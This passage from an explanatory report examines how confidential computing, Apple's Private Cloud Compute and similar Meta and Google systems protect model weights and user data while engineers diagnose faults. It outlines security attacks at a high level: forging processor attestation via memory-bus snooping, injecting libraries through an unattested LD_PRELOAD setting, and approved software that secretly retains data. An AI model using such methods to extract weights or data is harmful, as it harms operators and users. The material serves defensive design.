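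The processor side has had more serious problems. Gu and colleagues list twelve studies that found flaws in Intel's and AMD's technologies. In the TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that let them forge the processor's attestation. A server owner who did this could make an unprotected virtual machine look protected, so that a key server would release the key to it. The attack requires physical access, so the risk is greatest on a customer's own premises.

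### Whether it works for large training runs

The mode can protect training that fits on one server, but NVIDIA does not document support for using it in a large run across many servers.

On Hopper, the full mode allows only one GPU per virtual machine. A variant called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine but does not encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. It does not support Nsight either. NVIDIA's release notes still listed only single-GPU support for Blackwell in August 2025, but by 2026 NVIDIA supported up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink connections, enough to run many large models or to adapt a smaller one with further training.

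NVIDIA's confidential computing mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through host memory. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, this is because the network card is outside the protected area. Training clusters as large as the one Meta used for Llama 3, which had up to 16,384 GPUs, depend on GPUDirect RDMA.

Without GPUDirect RDMA, data for another server must pass through the virtual machine's memory, with encryption at each stage. The 4 GB per second that NVIDIA measured on early H100 systems is less than a tenth of the 50 GB per second network connection that training clusters often have for each GPU. Newer hardware should narrow the gap, but GPUs in a large run exchange data at every step, so even a moderate slowdown would be expensive.

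The mode would also make failures harder to diagnose. Some methods from the previous section, such as collecting stack traces from host memory and comparing hashes of tensors, should still work because they run as ordinary software inside the virtual machine. Systems that time GPU functions through NVIDIA's profiling library may not work. Engineers couldn't switch a failing job to devtools mode to examine it, because switching requires a reset that would erase the job from device memory. They would have to reproduce the fault on another machine, which is hardest for silent hardware errors.

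## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: inference servers without a shell or debugger

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode trusts whatever software runs in the customer's virtual machine. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, also restricts the software on its servers. They have no debugger and no remote shell (a way to log in and type commands). Apple built PCC to keep users' requests private, even from its own staff. Several of the measures would also protect model weights, though Apple does not state that as an aim.

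### What Apple left out of the server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an overview from 2024, sets out five requirements. One of them, "no privileged runtime access", means that staff must have no way around the protections, even during an outage. Administrators usually repair a failing service through powerful login accounts, which Apple considers very hard to limit while someone is using them. An administrator who backs up a failing server could copy users' data by accident, and criminals steal these accounts to get the same access.

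Apple therefore removed or replaced several standard parts of a server:

- **Shell and debugger.** A PCC node has neither, and nobody can turn on Developer Mode, the setting that allows debugging on Apple devices.
- **Added software.** Only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node can run. The list of approved code can't change while the node is running, and programs can't generate new code in memory.
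- **General logging.** Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the node.
- **Lasting storage.** The node encrypts its data volume with random keys and discards them at every restart, so anything written there becomes unreadable.

Removing a tool is a stronger safeguard than forbidding its use. AI Engineer gives the example of SSH in its notes on a 2025 conference talk about PCC: removing SSH closes an access path that a rule against logging in would leave open.

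Apple's engineers still have some diagnostic tools. Apple's security guide for PCC covers "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", according to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Apple's released source code includes components named CloudMetrics and CloudRemoteDiagnostics, according to 9to5Mac's *Security Bite*. The signing rule requires such functions to be part of the approved software, so an engineer can't add a new one during an incident.

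The general rules in Apple's overview exclude an ordinary core dump, although none specifically covers crash reports. A node is not allowed to keep users' data for debugging after answering a request, and a dump is not an approved log. A short record with the program's name and an error code could comply. Dumps would be especially revealing on Apple's own chips because the processor and GPU share memory, so a dump of an ordinary process could contain the weights as well as users' requests.

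### Which measures would also protect weights

| Measure | Effect on theft of weights |
|---|---|
| No shell, debugger or Developer Mode | Strong: an intruder with an engineer's account can't use these tools to read memory |
| Signed code only | Strong: blocks injected libraries and other added programs |
| Approved logs and metrics only | Strong against dumps, weaker against slow copying hidden in approved fields |
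| Disk keys discarded at restart | Removes leftover dumps, but a model's original files need their own encryption |
| Deletion of each request after the answer | None, because the weights stay in memory for the next request |
| Encrypted requests and anonymous routing | None |

Weights need further protection because they exist in more places than a user's request does. The request exists on the user's device and, briefly, on the nodes that process it, while the company has copies of the weights wherever it trains, tests and stores the model. A thief would probably try those systems before a PCC node.

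A user's device sends a request only after the node shows through attestation that it runs software listed in a public log. This check protects the user but not the weights already on the node. To protect the weights in the same way, an operator would need a key server like the one in the previous section.

People who control Apple's release process could also approve a version that copies weights. The public log would permanently record that version, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software for inspection, and sending out the 1 TB example model takes only 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s. The log could help investigators afterwards and might deter an insider, but it would not stop the theft.

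Apple's rewards for security researchers reflect its focus on users. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on a node and up to $250,000 for obtaining users' request data outside the protected system, but has no category for stolen weights. It also lists $100,000 for running code that attestation does not cover, and a flaw that allowed this would endanger weights as much as user data.

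### How outsiders check the software

Apple publishes the software of every production release, along with a Virtual Research Environment that runs it in a virtual machine on a Mac. The virtual machine's boot process and kernel differ slightly from a real node's, but the other software runs unchanged. Researchers can start a release in this environment, modify it and attach a debugger. Apple has also released the source code of some components, including splunkloggingd, the program that filters a node's logs.

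The environment uses demonstration models, so researchers can debug the software without getting the production weights. A company could do the same for its own engineers.

The published software doesn't fully show how the live service behaves, because a check in the code can be inactive in production. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, altered the access tokens that a Mac sends with its requests. Apple's published source code checks the signature on one type of token, but the live service accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had replaced with zeros. It also accepted some "one-time" tokens two to five times. An attacker would still need a valid token, and neither flaw gives access to a node's memory.

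Dittmar and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and compare the results, and that the programs lack the function names that make compiled code easier to read. The table of contents of Apple's guide mentions properties that operators can change while a node is running, so a reviewer has to examine both the code and what those settings can do.

The monitoring agent example showed that approved software can pass attestation and still copy weights. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built two small servers that process photographs and approved both in a simulated public log. One server secretly kept about 48 KB of data from each photograph, enough for the researchers to reconstruct the 64 × 64-pixel version that the server had analysed. Both servers passed the same checks and returned identical images for all 27 test photographs.

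The experiment ran on ordinary computers and found no such behaviour at Apple. It also left out researchers' ability to take apart the published software, which is Apple's main defence against a harmful release. Whether they would find a well-hidden function depends on how many look and how long they have. Husain and Nguyen recommend limiting storage and outgoing connections, which would restrict even a harmful program that had passed review.

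### PCC on NVIDIA GPUs

PCC ran only on Apple chips until June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. NVIDIA says these are Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. Apple kept all five requirements, including the ban on privileged access.

This combination closes more routes than NVIDIA's mode does alone, because Apple's rules remove the administrator who could otherwise read memory from inside the virtual machine. Apple also applies its rules to the host's software rather than relying on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from the host. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source version of the host software so outsiders can inspect it.

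Apple planned to phase in the full protections during the summer of 2026. It also promised researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. These nodes should run only models whose weights Apple is willing to have leaked. Apple still uses its own servers alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute

Meta and Google have built similar systems, also to protect users' data. Meta's Private Processing runs AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones.

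| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; NVIDIA GPUs at Google | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential computing mode | Google's TPUs, with AMD processors |
| Remote shell | None | None, including from the host | None on the TPU servers |
| What leaves for monitoring | Approved logs and metrics | Log lines that pass a filter | Combined statistics from a protected environment |

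Two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, audited Meta's system. Trail of Bits found that the virtual machine read environment variables from a file that attestation did not cover. An attacker who controlled the host could have set LD_PRELOAD, the variable exploited in the 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, to make the virtual machine load a malicious library and still pass attestation. Trail of Bits rated the flaw high severity, and Meta fixed it by checking the variables strictly.

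The finding matters for weights too, because an injected library can copy them. An operator who removes shells and debuggers must also attest every setting that affects which code runs, or reject settings from outside.

NCC Group also audited Google's system and found a timing leak that might help identify users, which Google considered low risk, and attestation flaws that could let an attacker disrupt the service. These findings don't involve debuggers or crash files.

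### Finding faults without a debugger

Apple has not published a full account of how its engineers diagnose failures, but the system's design leaves them four main methods. They can look for patterns in the predefined logs and metrics, test each release before it goes live, reproduce a fault on a separate machine, and restart or replace a faulty node.

Suppose a new release makes one node in a hundred hang each day. The metrics show that the affected nodes have stopped responding and all run the new version. The operator restarts them and rolls back to the previous version, which restores the service before anyone knows the cause. Engineers then send artificial requests to a test machine, where they can use a debugger.

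If the approved logs lack a detail that engineers need, the engineers have to change the software to log it and put out another release, whereas on an ordinary server they could log in and look. Apple also bans generating code in memory. Serving programs such as vLLM often compile parts of a model when they start, so an operator who copied this rule would have to compile those parts before release.

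Rare faults are the hardest to reproduce. If a fault occurs once in a million requests, it will occur about every 17 minutes on a service with 1,000 nodes that each handle one request a second. On ten test machines working at the same speed, it will occur about every 28 hours, and only if the artificial requests resemble the real ones closely enough to trigger it.

### What this costs

No public figures appear to exist on how much longer diagnosis takes on these systems, or how many faults go unexplained. Apple's decision to keep the same rules for its 2026 expansion suggests that it finds these difficulties tolerable. But Apple controls the whole software stack and offers a limited set of features, which makes testing easier than it would be for a company whose customers can send a model anything.

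The closest public evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2025 described three overlapping bugs that had made its Claude models' answers worse. The first began in early August, and Anthropic was still completing fixes in mid-September. It said its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Those controls restricted access to users' text, so the case doesn't show how much harder it is to fix bugs without debuggers. One of the bugs also behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were on, so a debugger would not have been a reliable way to find it.

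ClickHouse, which runs a cloud database, has moved in the opposite direction from Apple. In February 2026 it started collecting crash reports from customers' servers so that it could fix faults faster. It warns that the reports may include passwords, encryption keys and other data from memory. Customers can opt out, and ClickHouse automatically excludes services that must meet US health-privacy rules or payment-card standards. It evidently considers the reports worth the risk for most customers but not for the most sensitive data. Model weights should be excluded too if losing them would be very damaging.

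### When engineers might still want the tools

The case for keeping some tools on production inference nodes is that some faults are hard to recreate elsewhere. Some appear only under real traffic, when many requests of different lengths share a GPU. As on a training cluster, restarting after a hang destroys the evidence, and tests on another machine can't find a defect in the original GPU.

Instead of attaching a debugger to a live node, an operator can take the node out of service and remove the weights first:

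1. The node records approved metadata, such as error codes and the functions that were running.
2. The load balancer stops sending it requests. Current requests finish or move to another node.
3. The operator restarts the node and resets its GPUs in a way that clears their memory. From then on, the key server withholds the key to the weights.
4. Engineers install debugging tools and test the node with random weights or a public model.
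5. Before the node returns to service, the operator reinstalls the approved software.

This reduces capacity only slightly, since one node in a thousand is 0.1% of the service. But engineers lose the state of the node at the moment of the fault, so whether the method works depends largely on the first step.

A GPU core dump without memory contents is often enough to diagnose a hang, as in the vLLM case, but its registers may hold fragments of a user's request. A company that only needs to protect its weights can accept this, but Apple's rules would require the node to analyse the dump itself and send out only the function name and line number.

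This approach works better for suspected hardware errors, because the engineers test the same GPU that misbehaved. Tests with random weights can miss some defects, so before wiping the node, the operator can have it run fixed test prompts through the real model and report only whether the results match those of a healthy node. The software has to process the prompts the same way each time, because the results can otherwise vary slightly without any fault. If the results keep differing, replacing the GPU is usually cheaper than finding the exact fault.

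Faults that appear only with both real traffic and the real weights remain difficult to diagnose. An operator could keep a few separate nodes with the real weights, a debugger and no outside connections, and require a second person to approve each session. Engineers would have to recreate the traffic from metadata, such as the length and timing of requests, because copying users' requests to those nodes would break the privacy promise that systems like PCC make.
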